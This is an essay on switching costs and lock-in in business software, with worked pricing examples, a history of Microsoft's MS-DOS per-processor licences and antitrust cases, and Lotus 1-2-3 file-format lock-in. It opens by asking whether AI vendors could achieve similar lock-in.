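# Switching Costs in Business Software: How Microsoft Became Embedded and Whether AI Vendors Can Do the Same

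## The economics of switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is the money and time a customer must give up, and the risk it must take, to change supplier. Most repeated purchases involve some switching cost. A company that has kept its documents, accounts and email in one supplier's programs for ten years faces a large one, and will often keep paying that supplier even when a rival offers something cheaper or better. Lock-in occurs when switching costs, or the related force of network effects, keep a customer with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting again. The incumbent is the supplier a customer already uses, and a product's installed base is its existing customers.

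AI vendors would like to hold their customers as firmly as Microsoft, the best-known incumbent in business software. Whether they can depends on what those customers would lose by leaving.

Microsoft's position rests on Windows, the operating system on most office PCs; Office (Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook), which displaced the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet and the WordPerfect word processor; and the server software IT departments use to manage staff accounts and permissions. Microsoft now rents much of this by the seat (per employee) as Microsoft 365 and sells an AI assistant, Copilot, alongside it. A frontier AI vendor, such as OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) or Google (Gemini), trains and sells the most capable AI models. Business customers use these models through ready-made applications or through an API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model and receive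 answers. Vendors meter that use in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. They often charge for the amount used instead of by the seat or the year, which is called consumption pricing. An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions so that it can carry out tasks. An open-weight model, such as one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, so many firms can sell access to it.

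### What ties a customer to its supplier

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of the subject, traces every switching cost to an investment that a customer has made in its current seller and would have to repeat with a new one. In business software, these costs take several forms. Staff who know one program need time to learn another. Somebody has to convert files and records from the old product's formats and check the result. Programmers must rebuild the integrations that let other programs exchange data with the product. The contract may penalize leaving early or contain a minimum commitment, which obliges the customer to spend a fixed sum over a period whether or not it uses the service. The migration may also fail, stopping payroll for a day or leaving the old email archive unsearchable.

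Most of these costs grow with use. As a company uses a supplier's software, it accumulates data, skills, integrations and procedures that tie it to that supplier. This process is called embedding, and little of it happens in a customer's first month.

A learning cost arises only once, because an employee who has learned both Excel and a rival spreadsheet can switch between them without retraining. A transactional cost recurs with every move, so a company that transfers its records to a new system and regrets it must pay to transfer them back. A contractual cost such as an exit fee only shifts money from customer to supplier, while retraining uses up working hours.

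Farrell and Klemperer admit that there is much less evidence than theory on all this. In one study they report, Greenstein (1993) analysed the mainframe systems that US federal agencies bought during the 1970s and found that an agency was likely to buy from its existing vendor, even after allowing for other reasons why that vendor might have suited it.

### Network effects

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. The effect is direct in a telephone network, which becomes more useful with each new subscriber. It is indirect when more buyers of a computer encourage more firms to write software for it.

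Switching costs and network effects both keep customers with their current supplier, and people often confuse them. Switching costs arise from a customer's own past choices, while network effects depend on what other people choose. If every other company in the world moved to a new supplier overnight, the remaining company would face the same bill for retraining and data conversion as the day before, but network effects would now give it a reason to follow them.

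Suppose two firms exchange documents and both use format A. Format B would be worth $20 a year more to each firm, but sharing a format with the other firm is worth $50 a year. Both would be $20 better off if they switched together, but a firm that switches alone gains $20 and loses $50, so it stays with A. The two firms can therefore remain stuck with A even if switching requires no retraining.

With thousands of firms instead of two, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the others to do. Klemperer describes a perverse case in which buyers believe that a company like Microsoft could win back the market whenever it lost ground. They may then all sensibly buy from it even though it never offers the best product or a low price. Markets with strong network effects also tend to tip toward one supplier, because a small lead attracts more users and so grows. Switching costs alone usually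 leave room for several suppliers because of how large incumbents set their prices.

### The stay-or-leave condition

A customer stays with its incumbent as long as

**price difference over the planning period < switching cost + difference in value**

The price difference is how much more the incumbent charges than the rival. The difference in value is how much more the incumbent's product is worth to the customer than the rival's, and it is negative if the rival's product is worth more to the customer. The planning period is how far ahead the customer counts its savings.

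Every term in the condition refers to the future. Spulber (2008) insists in *Unlocking Technology* that money already spent on learning the old system is sunk, and that a customer who counts it is making a mistake. The customer should instead count the cost of learning the new system.

Take a company with 1,000 seats that pays its incumbent $30 per seat per month. A rival asks $18. The company plans three years ahead, so the rival would save it $12 × 36 months × 1,000 seats, or $432,000. Against that it sets the following costs, all of them invented for the example:

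| Switching cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 4 hours per employee at $50 an hour | $200,000 |
| Data conversion | Files, email and archives | $80,000 |
| Integration | 15 connections to other systems at $8,000 each | $120,000 |
| Contractual penalty | Fee for early exit | $30,000 |
| Risk of failure | 5% chance of a $1 million disruption | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$480,000** |

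If the two products are equally good, the company stays, since the $432,000 saving is less than $480,000. The incumbent could raise its price to about $31.33 before the company had a reason to leave. But if the rival's product is worth $2 more per seat per month, the difference in value is minus $72,000, the right-hand side drops to $408,000, and the company leaves. It also leaves if it plans five years ahead, because the saving then comes to $720,000 (ignoring interest).

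The vendor's quotation lists the prices needed for this calculation. Switching costs are harder to determine because, as Farrell and Klemperer point out, they differ from customer to customer and are seldom directly observable. The seller, and to some extent the buyer, therefore has to guess them. Prices and switching costs also change over time, which matters a good deal for AI models because their prices change quickly.

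### Discounts first, higher prices later

A seller that expects its customers to become locked in has a reason to spend money to win them early. Farrell and Klemperer set out the simplest case, in which two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and switching sellers between periods costs the customer *s*. Neither seller can commit in the first period to a second-period price.

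The model can be solved by working backwards from the second period. The seller that lost the customer cannot profitably charge less than *c*₂ in that period, so the winner keeps the customer at any price just under *c*₂ + *s*. Having the customer is therefore worth *s*. Both sellers know this in the first period, so they undercut each other until the price falls to *c*₁ − *s*, which cancels the later gain. Over the two periods the customer pays (*c*₁ − *s*) + (*c*₂ + *s*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂, so the switching cost changes when the customer pays but not the total.

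That version ignores interest. Suppose a seller expects to collect a $300 premium on a software seat one year from now. At a 10% discount rate, the premium is worth $300 ÷ 1.10 = $272.73 today, and competition drives the first price that far below cost. If the seat costs $200 to serve, the seller would have to pay the customer about $73 to take it. Few sellers go that far, in part because, as Farrell and Klemperer mention, very low introductory prices attract people who will never buy at the full price.

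They also give a version with many periods, in which new sellers can enter freely and some customers leave the market each year. If 90% of customers remain from one year to the next and the switching cost is again $300, new customers pay 0.9 × $272.73, or $245.45, below cost. Old customers pay $300 more than new ones, which is only $54.55 above cost. Most of the gap between the two prices is therefore the discount to new customers. The margin on old customers is small because a rival that wins one can expect years of business and will subsidise the switch accordingly.

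Lock-in therefore need not yield excess profit. A renewal price well above cost may look like monopoly pricing, but the vendor may already have given up the extra profit through discounts when competing for new customers. Similarly, an initial price below cost is not necessarily predatory, because the vendor may expect to recover the loss at renewal. Assessing a software contract requires looking at both prices.

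Farrell and Klemperer warn against relying on this result, however. Sellers may spend their expected gains on advertising and sales staff, which does customers little good. They may also prefer to charge their existing customers more rather than compete for their rivals' customers. And buyers who expect to keep a product for years respond less to a price cut today, particularly if they suspect that it won't last. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise sellers' profits, but concede that they know of no convincing empirical evidence beyond some support from laboratory experiments. Even where profits stay at zero, the pattern of prices can mislead buyers. In Klemperer's example, printers are cheap and ink is expensive, so people buy more printer than they need and then print too little.

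### Large incumbents and small entrants

So far the seller has been able to charge old and new customers different prices. If it must charge everyone the same price, the size of its installed base starts to matter.

In a hypothetical market, an incumbent has 900 locked-in customers when 100 new customers arrive. A seat costs $200 to serve, an entrant sells one for $250, and switching would cost an old customer $300, so old customers stay at any price just under $550. At that price the incumbent earns about $350 on each of its 900 customers, or $315,000. To win the newcomers too, it would have to charge everyone just under $250, earning about $50 on each of 1,000 seats, or $50,000. Each newcomer might also be worth about $273 later, but that adds only about $27,300. The incumbent therefore keeps its price up, and the entrant gets the newcomers. A seller with only 10 locked-in customers would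 cut its price, because it would earn about $5,500 at the lower price and $3,500 at the higher one.

Farrell and Klemperer call the large seller in this position a fat cat. As a result, large market shares tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow. Fabra and Garcia find the same pattern in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*. In their model, the dominant firm charges more and concedes market share, and higher switching costs slow this process.

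None of this helps an entrant that needs a large share of the market to cover its fixed costs, because it must also win locked-in customers. If it charges everyone the same price, it must undercut the incumbent by the full switching cost of the most reluctant customer it needs. The customers who switch most readily are also likely to be the least loyal. Customers new to the market may also hesitate, for fear that the entrant will not survive.

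The opening for small entrants can also close. An incumbent that negotiates each contract separately, as sellers of business software often do, can offer new customers a discount without giving one to everyone. Economies of scale can let a larger firm undercut a smaller one and drive it out of the market. Bundling means selling several products together at one price, either for less than they would cost separately or without offering them separately at all. It makes competing harder for an entrant with only one product.

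### Do switching costs raise prices?

Farrell and Klemperer presume that, on balance, switching costs make markets less competitive. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) challenged this presumption in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* Much of the earlier theory had assumed either that sellers' products were identical or that customers, once attached to a seller, never left. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi let products differ and customers' tastes vary between purchases, so customers sometimes switch despite the cost. They then computed the prices that two equal sellers would set if both looked ahead.

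The average price paid fell and then rose as the switching cost increased. It was 1.81 in the model's units with no switching cost, 1.44 with a switching cost of 2, 1.86 at 4, and 2.81 at 8.

Switching costs give sellers two opposing motives. A seller wants to harvest its loyal customers by charging them more, but it also wants to invest by cutting its price today to have more loyal customers tomorrow. The challenger cuts its price to win customers from the incumbent, and the incumbent, anticipating this, keeps its own price down. When Dubé and colleagues made the sellers ignore the future, only the harvesting motive remained, and in their main specification prices rose with switching costs from the start. When sellers look ahead, the average price turns upward at about the point where the challenger's price reaches zero, the lowest the model allows. Dubé and colleagues emphasize retention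 as the explanation, because charging loyal customers more is more profitable when they leave less often. The challenger's inability to cut its price any further may also play a part.

*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* estimates switching costs for real products from the shopping records of households in a Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995, 354 of them for orange juice and 444 for margarine. Households that tried another brand on sale and kept buying it after the price returned to normal are evidence of these costs. The average switching cost was 13% of the product's price for margarine and 19% for orange juice, and around 60% for the most attached households. At those levels, simulated prices were lower than with no switching costs. In the published version of the paper, the reduction was as much as 18%, and prices did not rise even when the switching cost was about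 as large as the product's price.

The comparison with orange juice does little to settle whether business software is on the falling or the rising part of the curve, because the ratio of switching cost to price depends on what counts as one purchase. In the 1,000-seat example, the switching cost is $480 a seat. That is 133% of the incumbent's price if one purchase is a year's subscription, and 44% if it is a three-year contract.

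In a business market, by contrast, Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that lower switching costs led to lower prices. The study looked at toll-free 800 numbers in the United States, which customers at first could not keep when they changed telephone companies. When new rules let customers keep their numbers, AT&T and MCI reduced their prices, and reduced them more on larger contracts, where customers had probably been more locked in.

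This is compatible with the orange juice result if the 800 numbers started high on the rising part of the curve. Rhodes (2013) shows in a theoretical model that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run. Their effect also depends on how evenly matched the sellers are. In a study of beer, He and Siebert (2021) found that the firm with the high-quality product is better shielded from price competition, because its customers are less likely to switch to the low-quality one. Fabra and Garcia find that higher switching costs raise current prices when one firm is sufficiently dominant, and intensify competition only once the firms have become more alike. They conclude that switching costs are a concern mainly in concentrated markets. Office software has long been a concentrated market, so the result of Dubé and colleagues offers its buyers little reassurance.

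### Can coordination and contracts undo lock-in?

Spulber thinks economists have greatly exaggerated technological lock-in. The argument is mostly about network effects. Two firms stuck with format A could agree to move to B, and since both would gain, neither would need a court to enforce the agreement. If they disagreed about which format was better, the one with more to gain could pay the other. Where there are too many buyers for that, Spulber expects the sellers to coordinate them through introductory prices, advertising and mass distribution, which can help each buyer learn what the others are likely to choose.

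Buyers may be able to use several competing suppliers at the same time, which is called multi-homing. Spulber gives the example of people who keep more than one web browser or media player on the same computer. The European Commission had predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate, and Spulber treats the rise of Adobe Flash Player and Apple iTunes as proof that the prediction was wrong.

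Spulber also argues that sellers have their own reasons to make their products compatible. When products are incompatible, each customer a seller wins makes its product more attractive to the next, so sellers compete hard on price. Compatibility removes that reason to cut prices, so sellers may choose it even when it costs more than it is worth to society. Spulber treats switching costs as ordinary frictions, like getting used to a new car, which sellers already offset with discounts.

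Farrell and Klemperer had already answered much of this. Buyers could solve the coordination problem by signing contracts to switch only if enough others do, but such contracts are rarely used. Buyers with different histories want different outcomes, and Klemperer notes that standards bodies can be painfully slow when their members disagree. The argument about compatibility also relies on a convenient case, because Spulber's model has two equal sellers that split the market evenly. A seller with a large installed base has more to lose from compatibility, since it lets rivals' customers use the same network.

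Spulber's point about sunk costs is correct, but it weakens the idea of lock-in less than it first appears to. The cost of learning a new system is not sunk, and the incumbent takes it into account when setting its price. A customer can therefore be right to stay and still pay more than it would if switching were free.

Contracts should work better against switching costs than against network effects, since only two parties have to sign. A large customer can ask for a cap on renewal prices before it commits. Quality is harder to specify in a contract, and a seller that has promised a price can still cut spending on support. Farrell and Klemperer cite work showing that a promise that covers price but not quality may be worse for the customer than no promise. Some buyers have tried to reduce the switching cost itself. In the late 1970s, US federal agencies used their procurement rules to push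 mainframe makers to make their systems compatible with rivals' systems.

Coordination is easiest inside a single organisation. Spulber observes that when employees adopt a technology because their colleagues have, the firm can manage the coordination itself, so it need not be treated as a market failure. The managers of a 1,000-seat company can move all their staff to a new file format on the same day, but they cannot do the same for customers, suppliers and auditors, who will keep sending files in the old one.

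## Windows on every PC: licences with computer makers and the supply of applications

Most companies got Windows, and MS-DOS before it, with the PCs they bought, rather than choosing it as they would choose an accounting system. The PC maker installed the operating system, which runs the machine and lets other programs use it, and charged one price for the computer and software together. Microsoft therefore dealt with a few hundred manufacturers, which dealt with the millions of users. This arrangement began with a contract Microsoft signed with IBM in 1980.

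### The IBM deal

IBM was designing its first PC that year and wanted an outside supplier for its operating system. The obvious choice was CP/M, the most popular system for small computers, but IBM could not agree on licensing terms with its maker, Digital Research, and the version for IBM's chip was late. Microsoft was already supplying IBM with a programming language and offered to provide an operating system too, although it did not have one. Microsoft licensed a system called 86-DOS from Seattle Computer Products for $25,000 and bought all the rights the next summer for another $50,000 (Shustek, 2014, *Microsoft MS-DOS early source code*). Seattle Computer Products, which had not been certain that the customer was IBM, later sued and settled for almost $1 million.

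IBM could have bought 86-DOS itself. *The IBM PC, Part 3* (Maher, 2012) reports that Bill Gates of Microsoft asked IBM's negotiator which of the two companies should buy it. The negotiator wanted someone else to be responsible for the software and left the purchase to Microsoft.

Accounts differ on how IBM paid Microsoft. Maher describes a royalty on each copy. Gates, in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, remembered a flat fee, along with restrictions that kept IBM from selling the system to other hardware makers. Gates helped plan the deal, and a flat fee fits the way Microsoft first sold MS-DOS to other manufacturers, so that version is probably right. If it is, Microsoft earned nothing extra when IBM sold more PCs, and further income would have to come from other companies' machines.

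Those machines soon appeared, because IBM had built its PC from standard parts that anyone could buy. Within 12 months Microsoft had licensed MS-DOS to more than 70 other companies, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Microsoft signs contract with IBM to create MS-DOS*. In the Smithsonian Institution's *Transcript of a Video History Interview with Mr. William "Bill" Gates*, Gates explains that this mattered because a software company could now produce one disk that worked on many makers' computers, where before it had to redo its program for each. Every compatible PC that Compaq sold gave developers another reason to write for MS-DOS, even if IBM lost a sale as a result.

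### A fee on every machine

Microsoft at first charged a PC maker $95,000 to install as many copies of MS-DOS as it liked. Around 1983 it began to tie the fee to the maker's sales. In 1988 it introduced the per-processor licence, which required the maker to pay for every PC it shipped with a given type of processor, whether or not the PC had MS-DOS installed.

At the Department of Justice's *Press Conference* (1994), Anne Bingaman, the head of its antitrust division, illustrated the effect with a Microsoft fee of $15 and a rival's fee of $10. Suppose a maker ships 100,000 PCs at those prices and considers putting the rival system on 20,000 of them:

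| | Paid to Microsoft | Paid to rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-DOS on all PCs | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Rival on 20,000, Microsoft charges per copy | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Rival on 20,000, Microsoft charges per processor | $1,500,000 | $200,000 | $1,700,000 |

The computer maker saves $100,000 by using the cheaper system under a per-copy licence, but loses $200,000 under a per-processor licence because it pays for both systems on each of the 20,000 machines. Charging less than Microsoft is therefore not enough for the rival. It has to offer a system worth at least $10 more per machine than MS-DOS, or give its system away.

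Microsoft often added a minimum commitment. Woroch, Warren-Boulton and Baseman (1998), in *Exclusionary Behavior in the Market for Operating System Software*, show that a computer maker that had committed to 100,000 units paid nothing extra for MS-DOS on each additional machine until it passed that number. If it shipped only 90,000, it had paid $150,000 for 10,000 unused copies, at $15 each. Microsoft could let the maker carry these copies over if it renewed, but the maker risked losing them if it left. This worked like an exit fee that grew as the maker's shipments fell further below its commitment.

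PC makers signed per-processor licences because their margins were thin, their customers wanted MS-DOS, and Microsoft charged a much higher price for it to makers that refused. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994) puts these licences at 20% of MS-DOS sales to PC makers in the 1989 fiscal year and 60% in 1993. Bingaman slightly overstated their reach when she described this as locking up 60% of the market. MS-DOS made up about 79% of the operating systems sold to PC makers in 1993, so the licences covered roughly half of the total.

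It is hard to say how many sales Microsoft's rivals lost because of the licences. Digital Research released its DR-DOS 5.0 operating system in April 1990 to good reviews, and by the end of the year it had 10% of new shipments, but by 1993 its share had fallen to 3%. Per-processor licences spread quickly in those years, but Microsoft also brought out MS-DOS 5.0, which matched most of DR-DOS's new features, and Windows began to sell in large numbers. A test version of Windows 3.1 also displayed a warning when it ran on DR-DOS, although Woroch and colleagues point out that it had found no actual incompatibility. Because all of this happened at about the same time, the shipment figures alone cannot show how much of the fall was due to the licences.

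Woroch and colleagues also consider the innocent explanation that charging for every machine stopped makers from under-reporting copies and users from pirating them. They reject it because Microsoft could have given makers a credit for machines that carried another system, which would have deterred cheating equally well. (Warren-Boulton later testified against Microsoft, so this is not a neutral party's view, but the argument seems sound.)

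### The consent decree

The Department of Justice sued Microsoft on 15 July 1994 and settled the same day. The settlement, a consent decree, banned per-processor licences, minimum commitments and lump-sum fees. It limited each licence to one year, which the PC maker could extend by one more. Under the decree, Microsoft could not forbid PC makers to sell rival systems or require them to take another product to get Windows. The decree also restricted secrecy agreements that would have kept software developers from working with Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft admitted no wrongdoing.

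Critics thought the ban on these licences came too late. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation in June 1990 and twice deadlocked 2–2 before the Department of Justice took over. Microsoft used the licences for six years, during which the number of PCs in the United States "virtually exploded", according to the *Memorandum of Amici Curiae in Opposition to Proposed Final Judgment*. By the middle of 1993, about 120 million PCs used MS-DOS. Banning the licences did not shrink this installed base, which attracted developers and buyers regardless of the contracts that had helped to build it.

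The decree also permitted volume discounts, which Woroch and colleagues show could have the same effect as the banned terms. A flat fee of $2.5 million for a maker with 100,000 machines was illegal, but a price of $2.499 million for the first copy and one cent for each further copy was allowed. Microsoft had already done something similar in South Korea, where it responded to a 1992 ban on per-processor licences with prices that dropped steeply near each customer's expected volume. The Department of Justice had considered restricting discounts, but it had no evidence that Microsoft had abused them and settled for a warning. Judge Stanley Sporkin reviewed the decree and rejected it as inadequate, but an appeals court overruled him. The decree became final in August 1995 as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1995). Microsoft had agreed to follow its terms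 from 15 July 1994, without waiting for the court's approval.

The decree did not reduce Microsoft's share of the market. A second antitrust case went to trial in 1998. In his 1999 *Findings of Fact*, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put Microsoft's share above 90% for every year of the past decade and at 95% or more for the latest couple of years. The Department of Justice had given a lower figure of 79% for 1993, probably because it counted PC-DOS, IBM's version of MS-DOS, separately. Adding PC-DOS's 13% brings the total to 92%.

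Microsoft also kept other ways of getting Windows onto every new PC. Its licence tied each copy to one machine, so a company that replaced its computers bought Windows again. In 1998 all the major PC makers agreed to sell very few machines without an operating system, because Microsoft would otherwise have charged them more for Windows. The operating system did not have to be Windows, but the makers told Microsoft that they had no realistic alternative.

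### The applications barrier to entry

Jackson's explanation for the missing alternative was the applications barrier to entry. It is an indirect network effect, and it works like this:

1. Writing a program is expensive, while another copy costs almost nothing, so a developer wants as many buyers as possible.
2. A program written for one operating system will not run on another until the developer adapts it, which takes time and money. Developers therefore write for the largest system first, and often only for that one.
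3. Buyers prefer the system with the most programs. They want the programs they use now, new versions of them, and others that they may need later.
4. The largest system gains more users, which sends developers back to step 1.

Gates had described the same loop when Windows 3 was new, in the interview *Serious Money; Bill Gates*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it is for a new operating system to get started. Suppose adapting a word processor to a system costs $500,000, each copy earns $50, and one user in 100 buys it. The developer needs 10,000 buyers to break even, which requires a system with a million users. The program would bring in $50 million on a system with 100 million users, but only $250,000 on a new one with 500,000, so the developer would lose half of what it spent. The new system might reach a million users if enough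 other developers wrote for it, but no developer wants to go first.

The one exception is what the District Court called the first-mover incentive. If the new system has no word processor, perhaps one user in 20 will buy the first to appear, which would bring in $1.25 million from 25,000 copies. Three word processors sharing those buyers would bring in about $417,000 each, and all three would lose money. A small system can therefore attract a program or two of each type and survive, but it will not get the variety that would draw large numbers of people away from Windows.

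The application counts in the 1999 findings fit this pattern. Windows had more than 70,000 and Apple's Mac OS had more than 12,000. BeOS, a system specialised in sound and video, had about 1,000 applications and 750,000 users, most of whom kept Windows on the same PC. A rival could in theory avoid the problem by copying the Windows APIs, the functions that programs call to display text or open a file, so that Windows programs would run unchanged. But Windows had thousands of APIs, and Microsoft kept adding more. Microsoft did not face the barrier when it released a new version of Windows, because the new version ran the old programs.

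The Cato Institute disputed that 70,000 programs formed a barrier. A rival did need fewer than that, since an office worker may use ten programs in a year and the ten most popular would satisfy many people. But a company has to satisfy all its departments. If its engineers need one obscure program that runs only on Windows, the company must either keep Windows for everyone or pay to support two systems.

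### Netscape, Java and the 2001 judgment

In the mid-1990s two products threatened to make the choice of operating system matter less. Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994. People installed it on top of Windows, so it could gain users without replacing Windows. Navigator had its own APIs and ran on more than fifteen operating systems, and a program that relied only on those APIs would run on all of them without changes. In May 1995 Sun Microsystems announced Java, a programming language also designed to let programs run on different operating systems. Netscape agreed to include Sun's software for running Java programs with every copy of Navigator.

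If developers had moved to these products, the loop would have stopped at step 2, because the same program would have run on both the largest and the smallest systems. Gates warned Microsoft's executives in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy was to "commoditize the underlying operating system". The danger was not yet close, since Windows 98 had nearly 10,000 APIs while Navigator and Java together had fewer than 1,000, too few for a full word processor or spreadsheet. Microsoft nevertheless built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and used its Windows licences to limit how far PC makers could promote software that might weaken the barrier.

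Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems, attempted to monopolize browsers, and illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows. In June 2000 he ordered the company to split up. Microsoft appealed, and seven D.C. Circuit judges unanimously decided the appeal in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the central ruling that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, though it did not find every act that Judge Jackson had condemned illegal. It reversed the ruling on attempted monopolization because the government had not properly defined a browser market or shown that barriers protected it. It also held that Jackson should not have treated tying as automatically illegal, and sent that claim back for a court to weigh the harms of the tying against its benefits. The judges cancelled the break-up and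 removed Jackson from the case for talking to the press about it. The government then dropped its demand for a break-up and settled for restrictions on Microsoft's conduct.

The part of the ruling that the judges upheld did not depend on proof that Netscape or Java would have succeeded. According to LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, a monopolist can break the law by acting against "nascent threats that are not yet direct competitors". Navigator had far fewer APIs than Windows, and nobody can know whether it would have become a serious alternative.

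### Did Microsoft simply have the better offer?

In response to the 1999 findings, Microsoft said that its industry was intensely competitive and that its innovations had benefited millions of people. By this account, it won because it sold good products at low prices and delivered them when its rivals did not.

The account fits the early years well. When the IBM PC came out, IBM charged $240 for CP/M and $40 for its version of MS-DOS. Microsoft had also delivered on time, while Digital Research, the maker of CP/M, was late. Even Attorney General Janet Reno, when she announced the 1994 settlement, said that Microsoft had risen to the top of the industry fairly and lawfully. The per-processor licence cannot explain that rise, because it came in 1988 and Microsoft already had a very large market share by the mid-1980s.

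The evidence on price in the later years is mixed. In 1992 PC makers paid only about $15 on average for MS-DOS. But a Microsoft study from November 1997 found that the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 and that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and Microsoft chose $89. It also set the price of Windows 98 without considering the prices of rival systems. The District Court said it could not tell whether PC makers were paying a full monopoly price. It added that a low price would prove little, since a monopolist might hold prices down to attract more users and strengthen the barrier to entry.

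OS/2 is the best test of the account, because its owner, IBM, had plenty of money and a famous name. Woroch and colleagues cite an estimate that IBM spent over $2 billion developing it. In late 1994 IBM released a new version, OS/2 Warp, spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers, and tried to copy part of the Windows APIs. At its peak OS/2 had about 2,500 applications and 10% of the market. IBM stopped courting developers in 1996 and kept OS/2 for a niche of large customers, mainly banks. IBM's own PC division had calculated in 1995 that it would lose 70% to 90% of its sales if it did not offer Windows 95.

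Warp went on sale a few months after the consent decree had ended per-processor licences, so a PC maker that installed it no longer had to pay Microsoft as well. Warp still failed, which suggests that by then the installed base and its applications were enough to protect Windows. This also supports the critics who had said the decree came too late.

Poor execution by IBM may also explain why OS/2 did not do better, though. Compaq and Dell competed with IBM in PCs, so they had an obvious reason not to depend on it for their operating system. IBM's attempt at compatibility may also have backfired, since a developer whose Windows program already ran on OS/2 had little reason to write another version. A better-run company might have done better than 10%, but it would still have needed developers to write for a system that most of their customers did not use.

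Linux is a better test of whether a lower price could draw users away from Windows, because anyone could copy it for free. It had 10 to 15 million users by 1999, but most ran it on servers, and few people gave up Windows for it on their PCs. Microsoft worried more about pirated copies of Windows, which were also nearly free and ran all the Windows programs. In 1996 the Microsoft executive in charge of licensing to PC makers told the company's executive committee that piracy was still the main competition.

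## Office: file formats, trained users and the defeat of Lotus and WordPerfect

Word and Excel now dominate office software, but in 1990 most companies wrote documents in WordPerfect and did budgets in Lotus 1-2-3. Customers of both products had built up years of files and training, yet by 1995 most new sales went to Microsoft.

### How a file format ties a company to a program

A file format is the way a program stores a document on disk. A spreadsheet file holds numbers, formulas and layout, and often macros, which are small programs that automate repetitive tasks. Many companies also build templates for staff to fill in. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists who doubt that lock-in is common, accept in *Major Markets* that many business users are reluctant to adopt a spreadsheet that won't run their old macros.

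Suppose a finance department of 20 people produces a monthly forecast in 1-2-3 in 1991. Twelve branches fill in a template and send their files to head office, where a macro opens each one, copies the totals into a summary and prints it. The department then moves to a version of Excel that can read 1-2-3 files but cannot run their macros.

When Excel opens a 1-2-3 spreadsheet, the numbers, labels and most formulas arrive intact, but the two programs calculate some things differently. If someone has typed "pending" instead of a figure, 1-2-3 counts the word as zero when it adds that cell to another. Excel's normal rules produce an error, which spreads to every total that depends on the cell. Somebody will notice that error, but they may not notice that the formula -2^2 gives −4 in 1-2-3 and 4 in Excel. Excel can apply the Lotus rules in a converted sheet, but the difference comes back when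 someone retypes the formulas in a new one.

Suppose a company's head office replaces Lotus 1-2-3 with another spreadsheet program while its branches keep 1-2-3. An old macro fails at its first step. Many macros were recorded keystrokes, and the keys /FR, which open a file in 1-2-3, do something else or nothing in another program. Someone has to work out what the macro did and rewrite it, and the person who wrote it may have left. Staff who typed Lotus commands from memory now have to search for them in menus. Because the branches still use 1-2-3, head office must convert twelve files every month, and the auditor may want the company's forecast back in the old format.

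If the department has 60 spreadsheets like this and each takes eight hours to rebuild and check, the work costs $24,000 at $50 an hour. Twenty copies of Excel at the list price of $495 cost $9,900. Even if Microsoft gave Excel away, the department would still pay about 70% of the $33,900 total.

The macros and the retraining are switching costs, while the branches and the auditor create a network effect. A 2014 message on a LibreOffice mailing list describes American law offices that liked WordPerfect and knew it well but moved to Word because their corporate clients sent Word files, though this is only one person's recollection.

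### What buyers paid for compatibility

Two studies tried to measure how much buyers valued the Lotus standard. Both used hedonic price regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to a product's price by comparing many products with different combinations of features.

Gandal (1994), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Spreadsheets and an Empirical Test for Network Externalities*, used 91 observations of spreadsheets for IBM-compatible PCs between 1986 and 1991. Each observation gives a product's list price in one year and its features, including whether it could exchange files in the Lotus format. In simplified form, the equation is

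**ln(price) = constant + *b* × Lotus compatibility + effects of other features + effect of the year + error**

The Lotus compatibility variable is 1 for a compatible spreadsheet and 0 for any other. In Gandal's preferred version of the equation, its coefficient, *b*, is 0.66. Since the equation uses the logarithm of the price, compatibility multiplies the price by *e*^0.66, or about 1.93. A spreadsheet that would list at $100 without compatibility would list at about $193 with it. The Lotus brand name added a further 58%.

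In *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996) analysed how the prices of spreadsheets sold between 1987 and 1992 varied with each product's installed base. A 1% larger installed base was associated with a 0.75% higher price. If that relation held for large differences, a product with twice as many users would sell for about 68% more. Products that used the Lotus menus cost 46% more on average. This figure is better evidence about training than about file formats, because people who knew Lotus 1-2-3 could use those menus at once.

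Gandal's use of list prices is an obvious weakness, because most buyers paid less. Gandal found discount prices for 25 of the observations, which averaged about 40% below list for expensive products and 42% for cheap ones. Gandal then assumed, unrealistically, that compatible products sold at half price and the others at only 30% off. Even then, a premium of about 38% remained.

The premium is harder to interpret. Gandal rules out switching costs because the market was growing fast. That seems too quick, because many new copies must have gone to companies that already had many 1-2-3 files, and new employees there also needed to open the old budgets. Compatible spreadsheets were also more likely to have good graphs and large worksheets. The regression controls for those features, but Gandal had too little data to include speed. Better programs sell more copies and fetch higher prices, so some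 of the installed base's apparent effect may be due to unmeasured quality. Some sellers may also have kept prices low to win customers early, and Brynjolfsson and Kemerer mention strategic pricing as a limit of the method.

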